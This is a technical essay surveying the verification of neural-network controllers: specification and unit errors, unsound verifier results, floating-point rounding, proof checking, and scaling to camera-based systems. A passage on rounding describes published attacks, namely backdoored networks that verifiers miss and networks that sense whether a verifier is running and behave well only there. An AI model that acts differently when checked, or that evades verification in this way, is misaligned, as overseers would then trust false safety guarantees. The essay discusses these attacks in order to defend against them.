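The network receives rescaled readings, *n = (s + 4)/8*, so the verifier has to check

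*|N + 16n′ − 8n − 4| < 1.25*

with both readings between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Suppose an engineer rescales the ranges but forgets the formula and writes *|N + 2n′ − n| < 1.25*. If both sensor readings are 3 metres, this condition accepts an output of 0, although the ideal output is −3. The verifier could then correctly prove a property that doesn't keep the car on the road.

To prevent such mistakes, Cordeiro and colleagues include a separate step between checking the network and proving the whole system safe. This step shows that if a network has the property over rescaled inputs, then the network combined with the rescaling satisfies the contract in physical units. Engineers often do this informally. The step becomes harder when an input isn't continuous. If 0 means a switch is off and 1 means it is on, a verifier that checks the whole range from 0 to 1 may report a violation at 0.97, a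 value that never occurs. Checking the two cases separately avoids this, but ten switches would produce 1,024 combinations.

### Choosing the operating conditions

Somebody also has to decide which situations the guarantee should cover. The check of the collision-avoidance networks, for example, covered only certain height differences and times to collision. A narrower range would leave more flights without a guarantee, but a much wider one might include encounters in which no advice can prevent a collision, and then every network would fail the check.

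Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for this decision in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Their work, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), responds to draft European guidelines that require developers to define operating conditions but don't explain how. The framework separates the conditions for the whole system from those for the learned component, called its operational design domain, and records both in tables. The separation matters because an aircraft may encounter conditions that its network can't observe.

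The researchers applied the framework to pyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, and defined its operational design domain in more detail than others had for the same use. More detail makes omissions easier to find, but people who know aviation still have to judge whether the conditions match real flights.

### Can language models write the physics?

Modelling may also become easier to automate. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) asked language models to translate descriptions of 20 difficult motion problems, based on undergraduate physics, into differential game logic, an extension of dL in which two players can make opposing choices. The models had up to three chances per problem to repair syntax errors, using feedback from KeYmaera X.

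The checker then calculated what the formal model implied and compared this with the known answer. It also required a minimum number of variables to change, to block models that simply contained the answer. With solved examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 70% of the problems, GPT-4.1 on 45% and GPT-4o on 20%. Without examples, GPT-4o solved none.

One of the problems shows how easily a formal model can go wrong. An object travels half of a distance at speed *v₀*. It covers the rest at *v₁* for half of the remaining time and at *v₂* for the other half. Its average speed is

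*2v₀(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₀ + v₁ + v₂)*

In a textbook problem about an object that covers half its distance in a first phase, speeds of 10, 20 and 40 give an average of 15. Kabra and colleagues show a plausible formal model of the problem that allows any average. It defines the half-distance as however far the object moved in the first phase, and that phase can last zero seconds. The object then never moves, so the model is as consistent with an average speed of 100 as with 15. Fixing the distance beforehand and testing whether the object has reached the halfway point repairs the model. The textbook formula still holds only if the distance isn't zero and the speeds are suitably positive, conditions the textbook doesn't mention.

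The 70% figure could be too low as a guide to practice. No model solved the other six problems, which involved optimisation, equations with square roots or several complex phases of motion, but the best attempt at each may have been correct and just too complicated for the checker. The language models tested are also far behind those of late 2026. But the figure could also be too high, because a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts passed. An engineer modelling a new machine would have no correct answer to check the five attempts against.

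Judging a generated specification is difficult for ordinary programs too. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), only 31.0% of the specifications that passed every test could be proved equivalent to a reference specification. Many of the others may have been correct, because a failed proof attempt doesn't show that two specifications differ. Engineers can at least check a physical model in another way, by comparing its predictions with measurements from test runs.

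### A correct proof and a car that crashed

That comparison is essential because a proof can be correct for a model that leaves out something important. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer a small racing car around a right-hand corner in a hallway, using distances from a laser scanner. For several of these networks, a reachability tool proved that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds.

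The model assumed that each laser ray measures the distance to the wall it hits. Some surfaces in the real hallway were reflective, and a reflected ray can make it look as if there is no wall. The researchers tested each network in 10 runs with most of these surfaces covered and 10 with the hallway unchanged. DDPG and TD3 are the two training methods.

| Network | Proved safe in the model | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
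|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, small, first | yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, small, second | yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, small, third | no result | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| TD3, small, first | yes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, small, second | yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The first network had a proof but crashed every time in the unchanged hallway, while the third usually succeeded without one. The error was in the description of the sensor, not in the proof's reasoning, so a better proof tool would have reached the same conclusion.

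The team reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five rays near the corner, which left only 24% of the first network's runs safe. But someone first had to discover that rays went missing in this pattern. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later automated part of this work by learning a model of the sensor's noise from real scans, and used the model to verify that a controller could take the corner. Learning such a model still requires scans from the places where the car will drive.

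### A study that could settle the question

A useful study would follow several teams as they verify the same few neural-network controllers, such as a cruise control, a drug-dosing device and a drone. Klein and colleagues note that the seL4 records don't show which proofs each engineer was working on at a given time, but that new projects could track this. The teams would log their hours as they worked, under separate headings for the plant model, the system specification, invariants and contracts, proof steps, tool settings and repairs. Keeping invariants separate would let readers count them as either proof or specification.

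Half of the teams would use language models. Independent engineers would then compare every plant model with measurements from the real machine and look for missing requirements. Without this step, a team could appear efficient because it had proved something too weak. If language models removed most of the total hours without making the specifications worse, proof would have been the bottleneck. If the teams still spent most of their original hours on modelling and review, the bottleneck would have been specification.

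The teams should also retrain each network, replace one sensor and log the hours again, because later changes may require a different mix of proof and specification work than the first proof did.

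## Whether automatic verdicts can be trusted

Automation saves effort only if nobody has to recheck its answers. An "unsafe" verdict is easy to recheck because it normally comes with a counterexample that anyone can run through the network. But the crosswind theorem of Daggitt and colleagues depends on a "safe" verdict, which comes with no counterexample for an engineer to run.

A tool is sound if it never reports "safe" for a system that violates the specification. Most network verifiers use methods that are sound in theory, but the verifier can contain bugs, rounding can change its results, and the deployed network can compute something different from the verified one. A tool can also solve a different problem from the one the engineer meant.

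### Bugs that benchmarks have exposed

Testing for soundness is difficult because nobody knows the right answers to the hardest problems. In the 2023 network-verifier contest, Marabou reported "safe" for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

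Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoided this difficulty by planting errors. They trained 26 small classification networks to give wrong answers for a few chosen inputs and right answers for almost everything nearby, so that the usual searches would miss the errors. They then ran a much harder search, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the 206 counterexamples that this search also missed. A verifier that reports "safe" for a range containing one of them must be wrong.

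| Verifier | False "safe" verdicts | Problems with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. The bug concerned layers that average neighbouring values. For the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, such a layer might average each neighbouring pair, giving 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The library assumed that the pairs never overlap, so it would have computed bounds for a layer that outputs only 1.5 and 3.5. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

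The error rates don't apply directly to controllers, because none of these networks is a controller and small controllers rarely contain averaging layers. But CROWN-Reach, which analyses whole control loops, also uses auto_LiRPA. If two tools share a library, their agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

More recently, in *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested widely used verifiers on problems whose answers they could derive mathematically. They found an implementation bug and several issues with numerical tolerances.

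### Errors that a contest can miss

The yearly contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In the main part of the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues accepted 3,164 of α,β-CROWN's answers and marked one as incorrect. These counts don't measure soundness directly, because a missing or invalid counterexample also counts as incorrect. A new tool, Agate, had 955 results marked incorrect, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

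The organisers can also reject a "safe" verdict only if some tool finds a valid counterexample, so they can accept verdicts that were never proved. SobolBox, for example, tests sample inputs and searches for extreme outputs. Its developer calls its "safe" answers "high-confidence but unsound", but the contest accepted 204 of them. On one benchmark of image-generating networks, SobolBox received credit for nine "safe" verdicts, although no other tool proved more than eight. A year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the same tool had 437 results that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample.

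Results on the vision-transformer benchmark that Marabou got wrong in 2023 raised a similar question in 2026. A tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 problems safe, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On a benchmark of ordinary image classifiers, ACT proved 35 problems safe and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's method may suit transformers better, but since nobody found a counterexample, the scores don't establish whether ACT's additional verdicts are right.

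Problems with known answers avoid this uncertainty. One of the contest's benchmarks translates 100 logical formulas into networks, and its creator knows in advance which 50 have a solution. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, answered all 100 correctly. The organisers plan to explore scoring such benchmarks against the known answers.

### How rounding can change a verdict

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose the last step of the car's network adds 1,000, 2.4 and −1,000, and the computer keeps three digits. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,002.4 to 1,000 and gets 0, but if it adds 1,000 and −1,000 first, it gets the correct sum, 2.4.

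In the crosswind example, the ideal output is 2.4 when the current sensor reading is −1.2 and the previous one was 0. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would find no error at these readings. But a computer that adds from left to right would output 0, which is off by 2.4, and the contract requires an error of less than 1.25. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use keep about seven digits, so the same failure would need values of around 100 million instead of 1,000.

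Training rarely produces such values, but an attacker can put them in. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two published attacks. Jia and Rinard wrote an algorithm that searches for inputs on which a verified network fails when it runs in floating point. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and built networks that detect where they are running. The sum above could serve as a simple detector, since its result depends on the order in which the computer adds. A network could use that result to behave well on the verifier's computer and badly in the car. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to attacks of this kind. They point out that many tools can guarantee bounds on the ideal output despite computing with rounded numbers, but those bounds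 don't necessarily contain the deployed computer's output.

A network can also change without an attacker. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, doesn't specify the order of additions. A graphics processor may run them in parallel, and the software may choose a different algorithm or merge two layers to save time. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which the same training run gave accuracies 2.9% apart on different platforms. Those differences arose during training, so the figure doesn't show how much a finished controller would change.

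Rounding also makes it harder to judge a counterexample. Suppose the car's network misses its ideal output by just under 1.25 at a reading of 3.25, the edge of the contract's range, and by exactly 1.25 at 3.2500001. One tool could correctly prove the contract while another offered 3.2500001 as a counterexample. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance on the input limits, so both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the limits. A counterexample whose output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but the organisers no longer use it to mark another tool's "safe" verdict as wrong.

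### When tools solve different problems

Two sound tools can also disagree because they analyse different systems. In the 2026 competition for whole control loops, one benchmark is a pendulum that starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 from upright. From 0.5 to 1 second, the angle must stay between 0 and 1. The controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command constant between readings. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the property.

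immrax, which assumes continuous control, refuted it, because under that assumption a simulation from the largest starting angle and speed doesn't reach the required range in time. Both verdicts can be right, because they concern different controllers. An engineer with an ordinary digital controller needs the sampled version, so immrax's "safe" verdicts on other benchmarks, such as cruise control, don't settle that engineer's question either.

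The results for a second benchmark, on a rotating body's orientation, are harder to interpret. Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as "falsified" in a table but write in the accompanying text that immrax verified the benchmark. They later attribute the different outcome to continuous control, which fits the table but not the text. According to the benchmark's description, the aim is to show that the specification does not hold, although the other three tools proved that it does. Someone would have to rerun immrax and inspect its output to find out which result is correct.

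Plain-text descriptions make such mistakes more likely. The competition's description of VerticalCAS gives rates such as 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound; the intended unit is feet per minute. A pilot descending at 25.5 feet per second, one of the benchmark's starting rates, is already obeying an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, but would have to keep accelerating if the instruction meant feet per second. The three tools that ran this benchmark agreed on every case they shared, so their developers probably all used the same unit.

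Network verifiers had a similar problem with VNN-LIB. Each team wrote its own parser for the files, and these parsers differed slightly in what they accepted. VNN-LIB 2.0 has an exact grammar and ready-made parsers in several programming languages.

### Proofs that a small program can recheck

Proving a verifier correct would guard against bugs in it, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible because a mature verifier is a large and complex library. The verifier can instead produce a proof for each "safe" verdict, and a much simpler program, called a proof checker, can check that proof.

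As a small example, take a network with one neuron. Its input *x* lies between 0 and 1, the neuron computes *f = ReLU(2x − 1)*, and the output is *f − x*. The claim is that the output always stays below 0.1. The verifier assumes a violation, *f − x ≥ 0.1*, and splits the problem into two cases:

1. If the neuron is inactive, *f = 0*, so a violation means *−x ≥ 0.1*. Adding the known fact *x ≥ 0* gives *0 ≥ 0.1*, which is false.
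2. If the neuron is active, *f = 2x − 1*, so a violation means *x − 1 ≥ 0.1*. Adding *1 − x ≥ 0* again gives *0 ≥ 0.1*.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how a verifier records such an argument. The proof is a tree of cases, and each final case lists the multipliers to apply to the inequalities before adding them. Here all the multipliers are 1. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, does the arithmetic and looks for a contradiction in each case. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the split.

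The checker must also be reliable. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so it could make rounding errors of its own. Researchers wrote a second checker in Imandra that uses exact arithmetic, and proved that it accepts only valid proofs. Cordeiro and colleagues report that exact arithmetic makes checking slower.

These proofs can also become very large. If a verifier needs 10,000 final cases and each has 1,000 inequalities, a complete list of multipliers contains 10 million numbers, or about 80 megabytes at double precision. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the work by first building a smaller network whose possible outputs include those of the original. Any verifier can check the property on the smaller network. The method produces proofs only after a "safe" verdict. One proves the verdict,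 and the other proves that the smaller network's possible outputs include the original's.

Proof coverage is still limited. Marabou's proofs support several types of neuron with piecewise-linear graphs, such as ReLU, but the quadrotor and docking controllers in the closed-loop competition use sigmoid and tanh neurons, whose graphs are curved. The network-verifier contest doesn't yet require proofs for "safe" verdicts, though its organisers name this as a long-term goal. Its results therefore don't show how many problems a tool could solve with a checkable proof.

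The SMT solver dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, so a violation it reports may exist only in a slightly loosened version of the formula. Engineers can instead check certificates in Lean. A Lean proof applies to the exact inequality, but in the tests of LLM2Cert it took much longer than an SMT solver's answer.

### Leaving room for rounding

A proof checker confirms facts about the network in the file, but the car's computer rounds its results, so its outputs can differ. Rounding-aware analysis tries to account for this by adding the largest possible rounding error to the bounds. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding normally changes the result of one operation by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. If a neuron adds 64 products whose absolute values total at most 100, its rounding error is at most about 0.0004, whatever the order of the additions. The analysis carries this error through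 the later layers. If the final error is at most 0.001, an engineer who needs a tolerance of 1.25 in the car can use the verifier to prove a tolerance of 1.249.

The same calculation would catch the earlier trick. With values of 100 million, the possible rounding error in the sum is about 24, so the tool would return "unknown" instead of a false "safe". For a small controller with ordinary weights, the extra margin should make little difference. But the simple formula holds only if the computer performs the expected additions and multiplications, and machine-learning software sometimes uses a different algorithm. Szász and colleagues argue that guaranteeing the output of a real deployment takes much more computation than bounding the ideal output.

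Engineers can make the deployed network more predictable by fixing the software version and the hardware. They can also convert the network to integers, often 8-bit ones, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the sums don't overflow. However, integer networks need different verification methods from those α,β-CROWN and Marabou normally use.

Another option is to verify the program that will actually run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 test problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and uses them to evaluate eight general software verifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues found that such verifiers struggle with the size and complexity of network code. They consider automated testing more effective at present, although it can't prove that the code is correct.

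### Using a verifier that might be wrong

An imperfect verifier may still be worth running because it finds faults that testing misses, as N³V did in Prebet and colleagues' second highway network. The 2026 contest, which included 60 problems from SoundnessBench, provides further evidence. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of them and Vibecheck for 39, while SuperSimple, which relies on a standard search, found none. Some of α,β-CROWN's developers helped create the benchmark, but Vibecheck comes from a separate team.

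A bug in the verifier does little harm when engineers use it to find faults, because they can run each counterexample on the deployed system and discard it if the failure doesn't occur. This doesn't justify accepting "safe" verdicts without a check. A false "safe" verdict can do more harm than no verdict if it persuades a team to stop testing or to remove a monitor. A team can tolerate the mistake if it keeps a monitor that has been proved correct.

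A team that wants to operate without a monitor needs stronger evidence, ideally a proof accepted by a certified checker, plus a margin for rounding. If no tool can produce such a proof, a second verifier that shares no code with the first would at least make it less likely that both have the same bug. Writing a second verifier has become much easier. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, came second in the contest with no incorrect results.

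## Whether the methods reach large networks and cameras

Verified controllers have mostly been small networks that receive a few clean measurements. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues checked against a control envelope had 270 neurons, and its inputs were quantities such as the height difference between two aircraft. Many cars, drones and robots use cameras instead, and their networks can have millions of weights.

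### Four kinds of size

Adding neurons to a verification problem slows each round of bound propagation, but the running time grows at a manageable rate. Adding inputs or state variables makes splitting take far longer, because the number of pieces grows exponentially. Errors can also build up more over a larger number of time steps.

The number of weights alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results in the 2026 network-verifier contest, as reported by Ladner and colleagues. "Solved" means the tool found a proof or a valid counterexample.

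| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft turn advice) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| Camera-based taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 60 of 60 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
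| Vision transformers | up to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. Five tools solved all 32 lattice problems. The transformers are far smaller, yet α,β-CROWN solved fewer than two thirds of the transformer problems. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operations, which are harder to bound. The transformer benchmark also excludes problems that basic bound propagation could already solve, so the success rate would be higher on an unfiltered sample.

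Verifying small networks has become much faster. α,β-CROWN usually needed about two seconds for an ACAS Xu proof, whereas the original study took between seconds and days per problem and left some unfinished. Most of α,β-CROWN's TinyImageNet proofs took less than 40 seconds.

However, the properties checked on large networks are often narrow. Each VGGNet-16 problem concerns small changes to one photograph, and in some cases only a single pixel may change. In another benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters must recognise an object while the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems, but the permitted movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a camera on a moving car shifts between two frames.

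### Hard in theory, often manageable in practice

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) note in *(DNN)²* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. When the conditions on the inputs and outputs are linear, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but no known method is guaranteed to decide quickly, for every network, whether one exists. Such a method could be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

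The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃* are each 0 for false or 1 for true, and the puzzle requires at least one of the following to hold: *x₁* is true, *x₂* is false or *x₃* is true. The neuron *ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)* outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 otherwise. A puzzle with more conditions needs one such neuron for each. A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so extra neurons compute *x − ReLU(2x − 1)* for each input, which is positive only when *x* is strictly between 0 and 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero solves the puzzle, so a verifier that always found such an input, or proved that none exists, could solve any puzzle of this kind.

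This result is about the worst case. The contest's benchmark with known answers consists of such puzzles. Four tools solved all of them, although 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations.

Trained controllers are often easier to verify because most of their neurons can't switch between active and inactive within the range being checked. A neuron that computes *ReLU(2x − 1)* outputs zero for every *x* up to 0.5, so the tool can replace it with zero on that range. In CLIPPER's unicycle test, only 7 of the 500 neurons could switch, which leaves at most 128 combinations of active and inactive neurons instead of up to 2⁵⁰⁰. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that more neurons can switch, which makes the network harder to verify even though it still computes the same function.

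Some networks remain difficult to verify even after training designed to make them provably robust. One benchmark's creator ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The verifier timed out on about 5% of the problems overall and on 14% for one of the networks.

### One pass or a whole loop

A network verifier usually checks one pass through a network. In a closed loop, each output affects the next input. If a controller with 100 neurons acts 500 times, the full calculation contains 50,000 neurons and 500 copies of the plant's equations. This is why the tools in the closed-loop competition can have difficulty with controllers much smaller than the contest's image classifiers.

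A certificate avoids the long calculation because its inequality covers only one step. But the inequality must hold throughout a region, and it combines the controller, the plant and the certificate. The contest included 80 problems of this kind for a quadrotor with six state variables. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, but no other tool solved more than nine. PyRAT solved eight, although it had solved every ACAS Xu problem.

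To keep these problems simple, their creators replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof about the network applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

### Tighter bounds

Several methods from 2026 reduce the need for splitting. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) starts from the observation that the best straight-line bound for a single neuron may not give the best bound for the whole network.

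For example, suppose a tool needs a lower bound on *ReLU(z) − 0.5z* for *z* between −1 and 1. The lines 0, *0.5z* and *z* all lie on or below the ReLU's graph and leave the same area between line and graph. Using 0 or *z* gives a lower bound of −0.5, while using *0.5z* gives 0, the exact minimum. The paper's method chooses the lines for all neurons together and also works for other types of neuron. This could help with controllers such as those for the quadrotor and docking problems, which use sigmoid and tanh neurons.

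Other losses come from the shape of the input set. Sometimes a specification limits the total size of a change rather than each input separately. With two inputs, the allowed changes form a disc, and the corners of the smallest box around it are 1.4 times as far from the centre as the disc's edge. For a colour image with 3,072 values, the corners are 55 times as far away. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, preserve more of the rounded shape as it passes through the layers. They measured verified accuracy, the share of test images for which the verifier proves that no allowed change makes the network's answer wrong. On five image classifiers, verified accuracy rose by 17% to 57.5% compared with the best earlier methods.

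Zhang and colleagues went further by keeping information about products of neuron values. The output *y* of a ReLU neuron with input *z* satisfies *y ≥ 0*, *y ≥ z* and *y(y − z) = 0*, and linear methods can only approximate the last equation. On random networks with two inputs, ten neurons and one output, the new bound matched the exact answer in 95% of tests. The standard method for solving the same relaxation ran out of memory on a network with 11 layers of 11 neurons. The researchers' faster method avoids this, but confirming that its answer is valid still requires solving a problem of the original size. They also do not establish whether the bounds stay this tight for larger, trained networks.

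Perception networks turn images into estimates of position or distance. Tighter network bounds should help these networks more than they help small controllers, because perception networks have many more neurons that could switch.

### Modelling the camera

With better bounds, engineers still have to decide which images a proof should cover. If it has to cover every arrangement of pixels, a network that handles real scenes well may fail verification because of its outputs on noise.

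Researchers can instead train a generative network to produce the image the camera would capture in a given state. They connect it to the controller and verify the two as one network. The combined network's inputs are the state and a few extra numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, so the thousands of pixels become intermediate values.

The standard example is an aircraft taxiing along a centre line with a camera on its wing. In the contest's version, the inputs are the aircraft's distance *p* from the line, its heading error *θ*, and two extra numbers between −0.8 and 0.8. The aim is to replace the camera and controller with a simple formula of roughly this form:

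*command = a·p + b·θ + c, give or take a fixed margin*

The coefficients differ between regions of states, and the verifier has to prove that the combined network stays within the margin in each region. Where the proof succeeds, a reachability tool can use the formula instead of processing images. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) studies the same task, along with a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects an obstacle. Earlier work on taxiing divided the starting states into 128 × 128 cells, or 16,384. That is practical for two state variables, but dividing twelve variables the same way would give about 2 × 10²⁵ cells.

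These proofs assume that the generator covers everything relevant that the real camera might see. The 2026 study tests its camera model by running the perception network on generated frames and comparing the estimates with the true states. Its plots of the median and middle half of the estimates can reveal a systematic error, but a safety proof also depends on the rare images that give the worst estimates.

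*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses models that always produce the same output for the same input. Leaving out random variation gives the verifier less to analyse, but engineers have to account for changes in light or weather in some other way.

Much of the human work therefore moves from the proof to the generator. Someone has to collect images in different seasons and weather, choose the range of the extra numbers, and look for scenes the generator can't produce. One missing effect can make the proof useless, as reflections did for Ivanov and colleagues' racing car, which had a much simpler sensor.

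### Limiting the perception error

A perception contract limits how wrong the estimate can be, without describing images. The crosswind theorem already puts such a limit on its sensor's error, so a camera and its perception network could replace the sensor if they met the same limit. A larger error would reduce the controller's tolerance, and an error of two thirds would reduce it to zero.

Engineers can sometimes derive the limit from geometry. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses a geometric camera model to estimate position and orientation. As a simple example, suppose a 2-metre-wide sign at the stop line appears *2000/d* pixels wide from *d* metres away. At 40 metres, it is 50 pixels wide, and software that measures this width to within one pixel will estimate the distance to within about 0.8 metres. At 80 metres, the error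 can reach 3.3 metres. The braking car's monitor could subtract these amounts from the estimated distance before deciding whether acceleration is safe.

This calculation assumes that the sign is visible and has the stated width, and that the software finds its edges to within a pixel. Engineers now have to check those assumptions in rain, in glare and with dirt on the lens.

The contest also tested whether verifiers could bound the error in distance estimates made from generated pictures of a vehicle ahead. A generator produces each picture from a distance and four extra numbers, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays within a range slightly wider than the range of distances given to the generator. Of 21 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12, on networks with up to 68 million parameters. But the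 second network was trained together with the generator, so the results don't show how accurately an independent perception system would estimate distance from real images.

### Guarantees from data

When nobody can prove an error limit for every image, engineers can use measurements to find one that usually holds, commonly through conformal prediction. Suppose they measure the perception error on 999 new images and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the next image comes from the same conditions, its error has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th value. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. The verifier NNV includes a version of it, which its developers say scales better than their other methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

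A 99% guarantee for each image is weak when a controller uses many images. The automatic braking system acts 20 times a second, so it uses 100 images in five seconds. The 1% risks can add up to 100%, which leaves no guarantee. Engineers can instead record 999 complete runs, note the largest error in each and take the 990th smallest of these errors. This gives a 99% guarantee for a whole run. However, a retrained controller may drive the car to different places, where the camera sees different images, so engineers would have to collect new runs, which a proof about the physics doesn't require.

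*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines a generative camera model with reachability analysis. It gives up a fully worst-case guarantee to keep the computation feasible. A team using this approach still has to justify the camera model and show that the probability is based on conditions that match those in which the system will operate.

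### Large robot policies

Some robots now use general-purpose models that take camera images and written instructions and can have billions of parameters. Manganaris and colleagues argue that these robots call for more confidence in their behaviour because they may work in homes or assist doctors, but the complexity that makes them capable also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have.

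Even the largest network in the contest, with 138 million parameters, is far from this scale. It may be possible to verify part of a larger system, as in the contest's sentence-classification benchmark. There, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons uses them to classify the sentence. The verifiers check only the small network, and two of them solved all 1,080 problems.

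Engineers could try the same with a robot by verifying only the final layers, which choose the movement. But that proof would start from numbers computed by the large model, and it wouldn't show that those numbers describe the scene correctly. Engineers would also have to write the specification as a formula, which is hard for "put the cup in the sink" and much easier for "never move faster than a set speed near a person." A monitor can enforce that speed limit without analyzing the large model, if it can detect the person.

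### Which networks should control safety

One response is to let only small controllers make safety-critical decisions. Tools can check networks the size of ACAS Xu in seconds, and a larger network could still plan the route or propose actions. But a small controller needs accurate information. If the perception network misses a stopped lorry, a controller that meets its contract may still drive into it. The safety argument therefore also depends on the large perception network, unless another sensor, such as radar, measures the distance independently.

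Others argue that verification has to handle large camera-based networks, because companies will use them whether or not anyone can verify them. The contest results partly support this view, since tools can now prove some properties of a network with 138 million parameters. But a proof about a few pixels in one photograph contributes less to safety than a proof that covers every state a small controller can encounter.

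For cars and aircraft, the small controller currently seems the better choice wherever engineers can measure the dangerous quantities independently. They could then spend much of the effort they save on testing the perception system's error limit. This approach works less well for a household robot, because many of the harms it could cause don't correspond to a distance or speed that a sensor can measure. A small verified controller could limit the robot's force but couldn't detect whether the robot was handing a child a toy or a knife.

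## Certification, cost and skills as barriers to adoption

Even if a proof costs only a few dollars, a company still needs a reason to want one. A failure might be very expensive, for example, or an authority might ask for the evidence. Some researchers expect new rules for artificial intelligence to create demand for proofs, while others expect companies to satisfy those rules with tests and monitors.

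### What practitioners report

Brugger and colleagues published their interviews with 30 practitioners in October 2025. They excluded one interview from their analysis because the person had no experience with this kind of proof, so their counts are out of 29. Only nine of the 30 worked in industry, but 27 of the interviews covered projects carried out at or with a company.

Twenty-two people named criticality, meaning how much damage a failure would do, as a key criterion for deciding when a proof is worthwhile. Eleven said that verification works only with well-defined requirements, or is of limited use without them. Ten raised the balance of cost and benefit as a barrier, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". These numbers count the people who raised each topic in an open conversation, so the other 19 may still consider verification expensive.

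Neural-network controllers do well on the first two criteria, because a failure can kill people and the safety condition is often a short formula. They do worse on stability. Twelve interviewees said maintaining proofs was a problem, and eight complained that small edits break proofs for no obvious reason. Brugger and colleagues conclude that teams should aim their proofs at "frozen" code, although the same interviewees recommend starting verification early, when code changes most. A network contract eases this conflict, because retraining the network does not require changing the proof about the physics.

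Nineteen interviewees said that verification takes a lot of expertise, and nine said that it requires a different way of thinking from ordinary programming. The interviews took place before the language-model results of 2026, so writing proof steps probably now takes less expertise than the interviewees described. Eight interviewees already expected AI to help with proofs or specifications.

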